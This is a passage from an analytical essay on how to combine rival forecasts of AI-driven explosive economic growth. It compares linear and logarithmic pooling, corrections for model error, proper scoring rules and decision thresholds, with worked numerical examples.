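They also calculate how much natural resources would slow an automated economy. If land and other fixed resources receive a constant share of income and machines can do all the work, long-run growth equals the rate of technological improvement divided by that share. When technology improves by 1.5% a year, the economy grows by 30% a year if the share is 5%, but by 15% if the share is 10%. Growth of 15% is about five times today's rate but still not explosive, so the share a modeller assumes can determine whether the model predicts explosive growth. Trammell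 and Korinek put the actual share below 5%.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe results from GATE, a model of AI investment and automation that they helped to build at the research organisation Epoch AI. Tasks that AI cannot do held growth back less than Potlogea and Ho had expected. In the model's default version, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI has automated about 50% to 70%. They then added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose one task cannot move to another. With these obstacles, growth was 12% when 40% of tasks were automated, and it still became explosive around full automation.

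But GATE fits the present badly. Its default version has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and it puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. They aren't sure why actual investment is so much lower. They still think that a probability below 1% or above 99% for growth over 30% this century is probably miscalibrated. GATE's poor fit is a reason for caution about its results, but it doesn't support the models that leave automation out.

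Two 2026 papers are about the pace of AI research, which could speed up without a matching rise in economic output. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, and each unit of computing power has to produce more research. Both kinds of progress need a return above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles the result. His central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

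The 49% depends heavily on one uncertain input, the rate at which efficiency improves. Lasting acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. A modeller who had fixed the rate at a low value would have reported a probability of zero from the same equations.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth that becomes infinite at a particular date is harder to achieve than recent models suggest. Such growth requires the time for one round of the feedback loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each round takes a fixed time, progress can accelerate without becoming infinite. This weakens the case for the most extreme scenarios but matters much less for a 30% threshold, because an economy in which each round takes a year and adds 30% to output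 is already growing explosively.

### How an expert survey gives one in 10^141

Many of the saturating models give no probabilities at all, only a path for output under each of several scenarios. For a probability distribution Davidson turned to the expert survey in Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*. Their median for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. On a normal curve with those values, 30% growth is about 25 standard deviations above the centre:

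```
(30 − 2.1) / 1.1 = 25.4
```

The probability of a result that far out is about one in 10^141. Davidson also reports less rounded figures for the survey, a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 points. With these, the probability is about one in 10^137, so rounding the inputs changes it by a factor of tens of thousands.

Christensen and colleagues also asked experts for the 10th to 90th percentiles of average growth over the whole period, and never asked about growth of 30%. Growth averaging 30% a year for 90 years would make people about 18 billion times richer, so a minuscule probability is reasonable. But explosive growth only requires growth to pass 30% at some point. If growth were 2% a year for 80 years and 30% for the last ten, the average would be 4.8%. Under the same normal curve, the probability of an average of at least 4.8% is about 0.7%.

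Davidson reasons that an expert who thought explosive growth more than 10% likely would have given a much higher 90th percentile. That is true if the explosion comes early or lasts a long time. But five years of 30% growth at the end of the century, after 85 years at 2%, would raise average growth over the 90 years only to 3.4%. The experts' combined 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.6% and 3.5%, so this path falls within their range. The survey is good evidence that experts expect slow growth for most of the century, but much weaker evidence about what they expect in its last few years.

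### Findings, assumptions and artefacts

The probability of one in 10^141 is an artefact of fitting a normal curve to the experts' estimates. The estimates determine the curve's centre and width, and its formula determines everything beyond the 90th percentile.

Other near-zero probabilities follow from an assumption that the past will continue. Christensen and colleagues also used an econometric model in which growth varies around a constant long-run average. Davidson notes that a model of this type would give a constant average even if fitted to data in which growth was clearly accelerating, so its result is not evidence against acceleration. The same is true of models in which the modeller fixes the rate of technological progress.

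A near-zero probability is a finding if the model allows explosive growth and the data count against it. Davidson analyses one such model, in which capital and labour both contribute to production and research. With a cautious estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth explodes only if capital's share of income rises above 75%. The share is now about 40%, so growth does not explode in the model at today's level of automation. He also cites seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus ran on US data. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and extrapolating the other two put it around 2100. Davidson takes the tests as a reason to doubt that growth will explode before 2040, but they hardly change his view of the period from 2050 to 2100. Neither result could justify a probability of one in a million for the whole century.

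Davidson concludes that the standard methods may be adequate if this century resembles the last one, but are "ill-equipped" to judge the chance of a structural break, a lasting change in how growth works. He exempts expert surveys because experts can consider breaks that a model leaves out. He calls the experts' low probabilities the standard approach's most compelling evidence against explosive growth, but notes that the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

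Sceptics answer that extreme claims deserve low odds whatever the models leave out. Jones accepts that growth has risen from near zero to about 3%, but sees this as a precedent for adding 3 percentage points, not for multiplying growth by ten. At 30% a year, people would be roughly 1,000 times richer after 25 years, whereas average income in the United States today is only about 100 times what people need to survive. He also doubts that anyone could replace infrastructure so quickly, and expects the owners of old equipment and workers with outdated skills to resist.

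Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. He adds that a large rise in income could happen without unfamiliar goods. If AI let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise about a hundredfold, and a rise of that size over 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year.

Jones calls 30% growth "very unlikely" and declines to give a number. His arguments justify a low probability, but each depends on a judgement about bottlenecks or politics that could be wrong, so they can't justify a figure like one in a million. A forecaster who represents a sceptic's view with a fitted normal curve attributes far more confidence to the sceptic than his arguments support.

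### Allowing for model error

A forecaster can correct a near-zero probability for the chance that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

```
P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)
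```

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The full probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

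Now take a saturating model that gives explosive growth a probability of one in a million. Suppose a forecaster trusts the model 95% and thinks there is a 10% chance of explosive growth if it fails:

```
0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00500095, or about 0.5%
```

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of this 0.5% and the explosive model's 30% is 4.4%, up from 0.065% before the correction. The linear pool rises only from 15.00% to 15.25%. If the other model had given a probability of one in 10^141, the corrected probability would still have been 0.5%, because the first term is negligible either way. The correction therefore sets a minimum probability, which the forecaster chooses.

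| Trust in the saturating model | Chance of explosion if it fails | Corrected probability | Logarithmic pool with 30% | Linear pool with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 0.0001% | 0.065% | 15.00% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.0011% | 0.22% | 15.00% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.10% | 2.0% | 15.05% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.50% | 4.4% | 15.25% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 16.25% |

The 50% in the last row is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds. The 0.1% in the opening case is the result of placing 99% trust in a model that gives explosive growth a one-in-a-million chance, and assuming a 10% chance of explosive growth if the model fails.

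Trusting a century-long growth model 95% is generous. Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory is adequate, the model applies the theory adequately, and the calculations are correct. The probability that all three hold is the product of their probabilities, so even 97%, 98.5% and 99.5% would give only about 95%. Calculations go wrong more often than people tend to assume. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. For growth models the theory is probably the weakest part, because the dispute is about whether machines will ever be able to replace workers.

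Ord and colleagues argue that when a model's probability is already close to zero, doubt about the model pushes the forecast up, because almost any alternative is higher. They make this point in reply to the objection that doubt should make a forecast less certain without making it higher. Doubt likewise pushes a probability close to 100% down, but it has much less effect on moderate probabilities. If a forecaster also has 95% trust in the explosive model, and thinks explosive growth has a 1% chance if that model fails, the model's 30% forecast falls only to 28.6%.

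The forecaster still has to choose a probability of explosive growth if the saturating model fails. The formula is a linear pool that weights the saturating model's probability by the forecaster's trust in that model and gives the remaining weight to this second probability. If the forecaster uses the explosive model's 30%, the corrected probability is 1.5%, which already combines the two models. Pooling it logarithmically with the 30% gives 7.5% and counts the explosive model twice. A forecaster who stops at 1.5% has used a linear pool with a 5% weight on the explosive model, and differs from one who reports 15% only in how much he trusts each model.

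## What the theory of pooling supports

In the correction for model error, a weight of 95% meant a 95% chance that the saturating model is sound. By contrast, a forecaster can choose weights for the logarithmic formula without deciding what they are probabilities of. Much of the theoretical dispute between linear and logarithmic pooling is about that difference, although the theorems start from properties that a sensible rule ought to have.

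### The properties of each rule

The linear pool satisfies marginalization, so its probability for an event depends only on the probabilities the sources give that event. Dietrich and List point out the practical benefit that whoever sets a panel's questions cannot change its collective probability of snow by adding a question about hail. The linear pool also satisfies zero preservation, so if every source gives an event zero, the pool does too. This is much weaker than a veto, where one source's zero is enough to make the pool's probability zero.

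János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that only the linear pool has these two properties when there are at least three outcomes. The result also holds if zero preservation is replaced by unanimity preservation, which requires the pool to match the sources whenever they agree on every probability. Koliander and colleagues give a proof for continuous distributions, such as those over growth rates.

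The theorem is restrictive because it requires the same weights for every event. A forecaster might want to give the saturating model 90% of the weight on whether growth stays under 5%, and the explosive model 90% of the weight on whether it passes 30%. In the three-outcome example, with equal weights for the middle outcome, the pooled probabilities would then be 92.2%, 15.95% and 27.01%, which add up to 135%.

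Koliander and colleagues prove that a forecaster who keeps marginalization and gives up the other two properties must still use a linear pool, but can add one distribution that is fixed in advance and has its own weight. That distribution can represent possibilities that neither growth model describes. With 45% weight on each model and 10% on a third distribution that gives explosive growth a 5% probability, the pooled probability of explosive growth is 14.0%.

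The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, meaning that updating the models on a shared fact and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. This holds if the modellers agree on how strongly the fact favours each outcome. The fact then multiplies both models' probabilities for an outcome by the same number, L, before rescaling, so their weighted geometric mean is multiplied by L^w × L^(1−w) = L.

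The logarithmic pool with fixed weights is not quite the only rule with this property. Dietrich and List note that the weights may also vary, in a systematic way, with the probabilities that the sources report. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) therefore slightly overstate the result in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* when they state that no other rule has this property. Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI who recommends the logarithmic pool as a default, makes the same claim. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that the rule is unique under further conditions. In one version, the pooled probability of an outcome may depend, before rescaling, only on the sources' probabilities for that outcome. Dietrich and List regard the added conditions as technical and not compelling in their own right.

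Carvalho and colleagues report a second argument for the logarithmic pool, based on how many times more likely each source thinks one outcome is than another. If no source's ratio falls from one situation to the next, the pool's ratio must not fall either. With at least three outcomes, and under mild conditions, only the logarithmic pool always meets this requirement. They also prove that it is the only rule that always combines log-concave curves (a single-peaked family that includes the normal curve) into another log-concave curve. Preserving log-concavity is hardly an advantage when pooling two rival theories of growth, because the two humps of a linear pool accurately show the disagreement.

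| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | Yes | No |
| Zero preservation | Yes | Not applicable, as it needs probabilities above zero |
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity, with fixed weights | No | Yes |

### Why no rule has them all

Genest also proved that a rule with both marginalization and external Bayesianity must give all the weight to one source, which theorists call a dictatorship. The reason is easiest to see in the linear pool, because marginalization allows only rules of that type.

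Let p and q be the two models' probabilities of explosive growth, and let P and Q be their probabilities of some piece of news that explosive growth would imply. In the three-outcome example, the news that growth has passed 5% has P at 60% and Q at 2%. Pooling first and then updating gives:

```
  w·p + (1 − w)·q
  ───────────────
  w·P + (1 − w)·Q
```

This equals an average of the updated probabilities, p/P and q/Q, with weights proportional to w·P and (1 − w)·Q. These match the original weights only if both models assigned the news the same probability, or if w is 0 or 1. A rule with fixed weights can get every such case right only if one model has all the weight.

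Each rule can therefore be manipulated. Dietrich and List warn that someone can influence the collective probability by choosing when to disclose a relevant fact if external Bayesianity fails, or by redrafting the list of outcomes if marginalization fails. Counting the properties each rule satisfies doesn't settle which failure is worse, because dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve that Koliander and colleagues examine, more than either pool.

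Critics of the linear pool also point out that it does not preserve independence. Suppose two economies have no contact with each other, and each growth model treats explosive growth in one as independent of explosive growth in the other. One model gives each economy a 30% chance of explosive growth, and the other gives each 0.1%. An equal-weight linear pool gives each economy 15.05% but gives both together 4.5%, about twice what independence would imply. If one model is right and nobody knows which, this dependence is correct, because explosive growth in one economy would be strong evidence for the 30% model and so would raise the chance of explosive growth in the other.

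### If exactly one model is right

The best argument for the linear pool doesn't need any of these properties. Let A mean that the explosive model is right and B that the saturating model is right, and suppose that exactly one of them is. The law of total probability then gives:

```
P(explosive growth) = P(A) × 30% + P(B) × 0.1%
```

This is the linear pool, and the weights are the chances that each model is right. Koliander and colleagues likewise identify it with Bayesian model averaging, a standard statistical method in which the weights are the models' probabilities given the data. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and two premises. The first is that exactly one of A and B is right, and the second is that the forecaster would adopt a model's figure on learning that the model is right. A forecaster who accepts both premises must use the linear pool.

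Someone who accepts both premises and still reports the logarithmic pool's 2.0% implicitly gives the explosive model a 6.5% chance of being right, despite nominal weights of one half. If the saturating model's figure drops from 0.1% to one in a million, that implied chance drops to about 0.2%, even though nobody has learned anything about which model is right.

Two people who generally favour the logarithmic pool accept this argument. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thought there was probably less than a 1% chance that forecasters would end up simply preferring the average of probabilities, but he called the average exactly right when one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which. Sevilla recommends averaging probabilities when the sources are models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one forecast that assumes transformative AI will come from methods like today's and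 another that assumes it will come from emulated minds. A growth model in which AI can replace workers and one in which it cannot closely resemble that pair.

### If each forecaster holds part of the evidence

Linear pooling can fail badly, however, when the sources are people who have seen different things. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people agree before two coin tosses that two heads and two tails each have a probability of one third, and each mixed sequence one sixth. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Together they know that the result was heads then tails. The linear pool of their updated probabilities gives a third each to that sequence, two heads and two tails, while the logarithmic pool gives 100% to heads then tails.

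The veto is desirable here because each zero reflects something a person saw. But the argument has two limits. Harmonic pooling, which averages the reciprocals of the probabilities, gives the same perfect answer. And as Pettigrew and Weisberg remark, anyone willing to list a probability for every sequence could more easily have described the evidence.

People usually share a probability without the evidence behind it. The replies to *Average probabilities, not log odds* include a simulation of this case. An event starts with a 50% chance, which moves up and down as news arrives, and the event happens or not according to the last value. Several experts each look at the current chance once, at a random moment, and report it. All the experts are calibrated. The best forecast would be the report from whoever looked last, but nobody knows who looked when.

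Since the chance starts at 50% and drifts away from it, an extreme report probably came from an expert who looked late, so it should count for more. Averaging log odds gives it more weight automatically. In the simulation, this beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by more when the chance was more volatile. AlexMennen, who wrote the essay, objected that the experts were overconfident but conceded in the same reply that the model gave compelling reasons for averaging log odds, and later withdrew the objection. The simulation's author acknowledged that such toy models are weak evidence about which method to use in practice.

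The simulation's result also depends on its starting point. An extreme report is informative in the simulation because everyone began at 50%, but growth forecasters share no such starting point. If everyone had started at 0.1%, a forecaster still at 0.1% would probably have looked early, before seeing much evidence, and the one at 30% would have seen more. The two figures are equally far from the starting point in log odds only if that point is about 2%. From any lower starting point, reaching 30% takes more evidence than reaching 0.1%. A sceptic who thinks growth of 30% a year was always wildly improbable should therefore be impressed that anyone has reached a 30% probability, provided that evidence moved them there.

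Dietrich and List go further and deny that the logarithmic pool is the right rule for separate evidence at all. If every member of a climate panel has independent private evidence, and each has moved up to 90% from a much lower prior, the panel as a whole should be above 90%. No average can do that. They recommend multiplicative pooling, which counts everybody's evidence in full and the shared prior only once. For two sources and a yes/no question it becomes:

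```
combined odds = (odds of source 1 × odds of source 2) / prior odds
```

Applied to the 30% and the 0.1%, the rule gives almost any answer, depending on the prior.

| Shared prior for explosive growth | Multiplicative pool of 30% and 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.38% |
| 50% | 0.04% |

The logarithmic pool gives 2.0% in every row, so it matches the full combination of the evidence only when the prior is about 2%. It also falls short in Pettigrew and Weisberg's example of 200 coin flips, where it has the right centre but reflects only half of the evidence.

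Dietrich and List think the logarithmic pool suits groups whose members have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If the members all reach the same probability, nobody has private evidence that would justify moving the pooled probability away from it, so unanimity preservation is reasonable. External Bayesianity is also reasonable, because each new fact reaches everyone. Growth modellers fit this case better than the case of scattered evidence, since they mostly work from the same output statistics and the same estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find. This is probably the best theoretical argument for pooling growth forecasts logarithmically, and it assumes fixed weights.

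### What happens when growth passes 5%

In the three-outcome example, the news that growth had passed 5% raised the chance of explosive growth to 50% in the explosive model and 5% in the saturating model. The linear pool then gave 48.5% if the forecaster pooled before the news and 27.5% if the forecaster pooled after it. The logarithmic pool gave 18.7% either way.

The two linear answers agree once the forecaster updates the weights as well. The explosive model gave the news a 60% chance and the saturating model gave it 2%. The forecaster multiplies each weight by the chance that its model gave to what happened, then rescales:

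```
explosive model:   0.5 × 0.60 = 0.300   →  96.8%
saturating model:  0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010   →   3.2%

pool = 0.968 × 50% + 0.032 × 5% = 48.5%
```

This matches the figure from pooling first, so the order makes no difference as long as the weights move.

The logarithmic pool keeps its equal weights. Its 18.7% comes from the geometric mean of the updated odds, which are 1 to 1 under the explosive model and 1 to 19 under the saturating one.

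Both forecasters followed Bayes's rule. Each began with a proper set of probabilities, removed the outcome that the news ruled out and rescaled the rest. They disagree because their starting probabilities differed. The linear pool had given growth above 5% a 31% chance, with nearly half of that probability on growth above 30%, while the logarithmic pool had given it a 12.9% chance, with less than a fifth on growth above 30%.

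The two pools also differ in how news affects the models' weights. In the linear pool, a model that gave 2% to something that happened gets little weight in later forecasts. In the fixed-weight logarithmic pool, the news eliminates an outcome but leaves the weights unchanged. AlexMennen thinks this makes external Bayesianity undesirable in a rule that treats sources symmetrically, because new evidence should change how credible each source is. Sevilla accepted that weights should change when evidence about the experts arrives, but doubted that any arrives at the moment of pooling. AlexMennen replied that evidence about the world is also evidence about the experts, since some of them gave what happened a higher probability than others did.

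One can update the logarithmic pool's weights in the same way. The table sets out all four combinations.

| Rule | Before the news | After growth passes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weights updated | 15.05% | 48.5% |
| Linear, weights fixed | 15.05% | 27.5% |
| Logarithmic, weights updated | 2.4% | 47.6% |
| Logarithmic, weights fixed | 2.4% | 18.7% |

With updated weights, the two rules nearly agree after the news because one model then has almost all the influence. But the logarithmic pool loses external Bayesianity, since updating its original 2.4% directly would still give 18.7%. The linear pool gains external Bayesianity and keeps marginalization. This doesn't contradict Genest's theorem, which covers rules that use only the current probabilities, because updating the weights also requires a record of the probability each model assigned to the news.

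Growth passing 5% is unusually easy to interpret as evidence because it only rules out an outcome. AI taking over most research work by 2035 would be harder to interpret. Under an explosive model, this might be ten times more likely in a world headed for explosive growth than in one that isn't, while under a model with fixed technological progress it might be irrelevant. External Bayesianity, as Dietrich and List define it, assumes that the sources disagree about prior probabilities but agree on what each piece of evidence shows, whereas growth modellers also disagree about what the evidence shows.

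Koliander and colleagues propose a looser property that lets each source interpret the evidence differently, and the logarithmic pool satisfies it. The pool then updates by the weighted geometric mean of those interpretations, which here is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This keeps the arithmetic consistent but doesn't account for which model expected the automation.

### Growth models that overlap

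The assumption that exactly one model is right holds only partly for growth models. Both models in the opening case could be wrong, for example if scarce land and materials hold growth to 15% a year, or if growth climbs to 18% and then stops rising. They could also both be right, but about different decades. Many models are also closely related, since the equations that Davidson thinks most likely to explain recent steady growth also produce explosive growth if one assumes that AI can replace workers.

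Related models make it harder to choose weights. Suppose a forecaster has three models. Two let AI replace workers and assign probabilities of 30% and 60% to explosive growth, while the third rules out replacement and assigns 0.1%. A linear pool with equal weights gives 30.0%, but only because two of the three models assume that AI can replace workers. Adding another model with that assumption would increase the assumption's total weight without any new evidence for it.

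It helps to put the weights on the disputed assumption, because "AI can replace workers this century" and "it cannot" are mutually exclusive and cover every case. The law of total probability therefore applies to them exactly. The two models that allow replacement are then rival estimates of one quantity, and the forecaster can pool them by either rule. The choice hardly matters, since the linear pool of 30% and 60% is 45% and the logarithmic pool is 44.5%. If the forecaster thinks the two assumptions equally likely, combining the 44.5% with the other assumption's 0.1% gives 22.3% linearly and 2.8% logarithmically. Nearly all of the difference between the rules comes from this second step, where the alternatives are mutually exclusive.

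*Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026) also proposes a mixed rule, but it divides the outcomes instead of the assumptions. The rule splits the range of possible values into regions, takes a geometric mean of the compatible curves within each region, and then combines the regions linearly. Kárný designed it for sources that overlap only weakly, such as separate echo chambers, and derives it from two general principles about staying close to what is already known.

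The rule would be of limited help in combining growth models. It reduces to plain logarithmic pooling when there is a single region, and normal curves produce a single region because they give some probability to every growth rate. To avoid this, a forecaster would first have to decide that the saturating model has nothing useful to contribute above, say, 10% growth, and that decision would largely determine the pooled forecast.

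Sevilla would average probabilities when each source reasons from one big assumption, and average log odds when each source has weighed everything. For models that are neither fully exclusive nor fully compatible, he tentatively guessed that the choice depends on how far the sources draw on different information. A reader objected that exclusiveness comes in degrees and that a person's considered judgement is also a model, so the line between the two kinds of source is blurred. One might also ask the modellers what they believe after allowing for their models' flaws. Benjamin Jones's judgement that 30% growth is "very unlikely" is a view of this kind, and it does not have to mean a probability of one in 10^141.

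The same reader asked Sevilla about a case similar to the growth problem, in which fitting different probability curves to the same data gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by many orders of magnitude. Sevilla preferred the average of probabilities there, because it shows that a possible fat tail dominates the uncertainty and that ruling it out should come first. The reader still preferred the median. With two growth models, the median and the average are the same. For badly calibrated outliers, Sevilla advises leaving them out or, failing that, using something like the median, so none of his exceptions leads to 2.0% in the opening case.

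Toby Ord, who took the other side in much of that discussion, argued that no formula can be right for every set of estimates. In his example, three people hold a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two see only their own cards, and each gives the third a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this while holding the king, so the third person must have it, and the right answer is 100%. Sevilla agreed with the general point but thought the dependence between the players' beliefs was unusual. A forecaster combining growth models also has to know how each figure was produced before choosing a pooling rule.

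### What a weight means

Under the linear pool, a weight can be the probability that a model's assumptions hold. People can debate it like any other probability and update it on evidence by Bayes' rule, but it can still be hard to learn. Suppose the explosive model's 30% chance by 2100 is spread as a constant chance each year. Ten years without explosive growth would lower its weight only from 50% to 48.8%, whereas growth above 5% raised it to 96.8%. The weights would therefore depend almost entirely on judgement for a long time, unless a model had also made sharp predictions about the near future. GATE's default version, which has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, would quickly lose weight without such growth.

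Weights in a logarithmic pool are harder to interpret. Carvalho and colleagues describe them as the relative reliability of the sources. Kárný calls the corresponding numbers in his rule forgetting factors, because an exponent below one flattens a curve and so discards some of its information. On the log-odds scale, a weight of one half halves each model's distance from even odds. That weight isn't the probability of any event, so a forecaster cannot check it by counting how often models with that weight turn out to be right.

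Statisticians can choose such weights without data in several ways, such as making the pooled curve as spread out as possible or keeping it close to all the sources. Carvalho and colleagues note that the first of these may not have a unique solution. They prefer to start with a probability distribution over the weights and update it with observations, though the data are sometimes not enough to distinguish one set of weights from another.

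A forecaster who doesn't know the weights has to average the logarithmic pool over all the weights that might be right, which changes the forecast even before any data arrive. If every weight on the explosive model between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average for the opening case is 5.9%, compared with 2.0% at equal weights. If the saturating model's probability of explosive growth is one in a million, the average is 2.8%, compared with 0.065% at equal weights. Averaging over possible weights is itself linear pooling, and it removes most of the near-veto that the saturating model has at a fixed weight of one half.

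## What scoring and decision analysis show

A forecaster can use theory to decide which pooling rule suits which situation, but not to measure how much a wrong choice matters. That depends on what happens to the economy and on what people do with the forecast. Scoring rules measure the first part by penalizing a forecast once the outcome is known. Decision analysis measures the second by working out what someone would gain or lose by acting on the forecast.

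### Scores that reward honesty

Some ways of grading forecasts reward dishonesty. Neyman imagines paying a friend, Skylar, for a weather forecast. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If her pay equals the probability she gave to the weather that arrives, an honest forecast earns her 0.54 on average, while announcing a 100% chance of sun earns her 0.70.

A proper scoring rule removes that temptation: a forecaster always does best on average by reporting what she believes. The two best-known proper rules, for a yes/no question where x is the probability given to what happened, are:

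```
quadratic (Brier) penalty = (1 − x)²
log penalty               = −ln x
```

The quadratic penalty never exceeds 1. If explosive growth happens, it is 0.980 for a forecaster who gave explosive growth a 1% chance and 0.998 for one who gave it 0.1%. The log penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and the log penalty keeps growing as the probability shrinks. Neyman recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

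### Each score has its own pool

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, proved that every proper scoring rule for a yes/no question has a matching pooling rule. Their construction starts from the gap between the two penalties a forecaster faces, the one for "no" minus the one for "yes". For a reported probability p of "yes", the gaps are:

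```
quadratic:  p² − (1 − p)²       = 2p − 1
log:        −ln(1 − p) + ln p   = ln[p/(1 − p)]
```

The matching pool takes the weighted average of the models' gaps and reports the probability with that gap. Under the quadratic score, the gap is linear in p, so averaging gaps is the same as averaging probabilities, which gives the linear pool. Under the log score, the gap is the log odds, so the result is the logarithmic pool.

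The benchmark is a forecaster who picks one model at random, with chances equal to the weights, and reports its figure. Unless the models all agree, the matching pool has a lower penalty than that forecaster's average penalty, whichever outcome occurs. The improvement is the same size for both outcomes because the gap between the pool's two penalties equals the average of the models' gaps. No other report guarantees as large an improvement. Any other report that did at least as well for both outcomes would be at least as good for someone who believed the pooled probability, and a proper score rules that out.

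These are the penalties when the explosive model gives 30%, the saturating model gives one in a million, and the weights are equal:

| Report | Log penalty, explosion | Log penalty, no explosion | Quadratic penalty, explosion | Quadratic penalty, no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model at random (average) | 7.51 | 0.178 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| Linear pool, 15% | 1.90 | 0.163 | 0.723 | 0.023 |
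| Logarithmic pool, 0.065% | 7.33 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0000004 |

Under the log score, the logarithmic pool improves on the random pick by about 0.18 whether or not growth explodes, as the theorem guarantees. The linear pool also improves on it in both cases, by 0.016 if growth stays ordinary and by 5.6 if it explodes. The logarithmic pool's only advantage is its larger guaranteed improvement. It scores 0.16 higher than the linear pool if growth stays ordinary, but 5.4 lower if growth explodes. Choosing it is sensible for someone who cares only about the worst-case improvement over a random pick, but that isn't evidence that 0.065% is a good estimate.

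Neyman and Roughgarden give a second interpretation, in which the matching pool is the true probability at which the models would be least wrong on average. If the true chance were 0.065%, the two models' expected log penalties would exceed the best possible one by an average of 0.18. If it were 15%, the average excess would be 0.86, nearly all of it from the one-in-a-million model. The logarithmic pool is therefore low because the saturating model would be penalized much less if the true chance were low, which is a strange reason to believe that it is low. A modeller who reported one in a billion instead, without having learned anything new, would pull the logarithmic pool down further.

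Their result is better read as a point about consistency, which is roughly how they motivate it. The log score treats forecasts of 1% and 0.1% as quite different, while the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same. Someone who has decided how much that difference matters when choosing a score has a reason to apply the same judgement when choosing a pool.

### The break-even chance

Since the log score is the logarithmic pool's own score, one might expect it to favour that pool in the growth problem. Whether it does depends on the true chance of explosive growth, t, meaning the probability that a forecaster with all the relevant evidence would give. The logarithmic pool costs more if growth explodes and less if it doesn't, and the two rules tie when these differences balance:

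```
t × (7.332 − 1.897)  =  (1 − t) × (0.1625 − 0.0007)
t / (1 − t)          =  0.1618 / 5.435  =  0.0298
t                    =  2.9%
```

The logarithmic pool scores better on average only if the true chance is below about 2.9%. Under the quadratic score, the break-even chance is instead halfway between the two pools' forecasts, because the expected penalty grows with the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance.

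| Saturating model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Break-even, log score | Break-even, quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.05% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| One in a million | 15% | 0.065% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| One in a billion | 15% | 0.0021% | 1.8% | 7.5% |

If the true chance were 5% and the saturating model gave one in a million, the linear pool would do better under the log score and the logarithmic pool would do better under the quadratic score. The log score matches the logarithmic pool, but it is the harder test for that pool here because it can heavily penalize a near-zero forecast.

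Nobody knows t, so the break-even alone can't settle which rule to use, but people can argue about whether t is above it. If one of the two models is right, t is the explosive model's 30% times the chance that this model is right, plus a negligible term. A true chance of 2.9% then corresponds to a 9.6% chance that the explosive model is right. In the opening case, with the saturating model at 0.1%, the 6.6% break-even corresponds to a 22% chance. A forecaster who chose equal weights because the two models seemed equally credible puts the explosive model's chance of being right at 50%, well above both.

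### From scores to decisions

A score averages over many possible uses of a forecast. Tammet and colleagues illustrate this with a system that can send a doubtful answer for human review. Review costs a fraction c of the loss it would prevent, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above c. Two forecasts lead to different actions only when c lies between them. Any well-behaved proper score is a weighted total of the losses over all values of c, and scores differ only in the weights.

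The quadratic score weights every threshold equally, while the log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Under the log score, the total weight between two forecasts is therefore their difference in log odds, which is 5.6 for pooled forecasts of 15% and 0.065%. Under the quadratic score, the same forecasts are only 15 percentage points apart.

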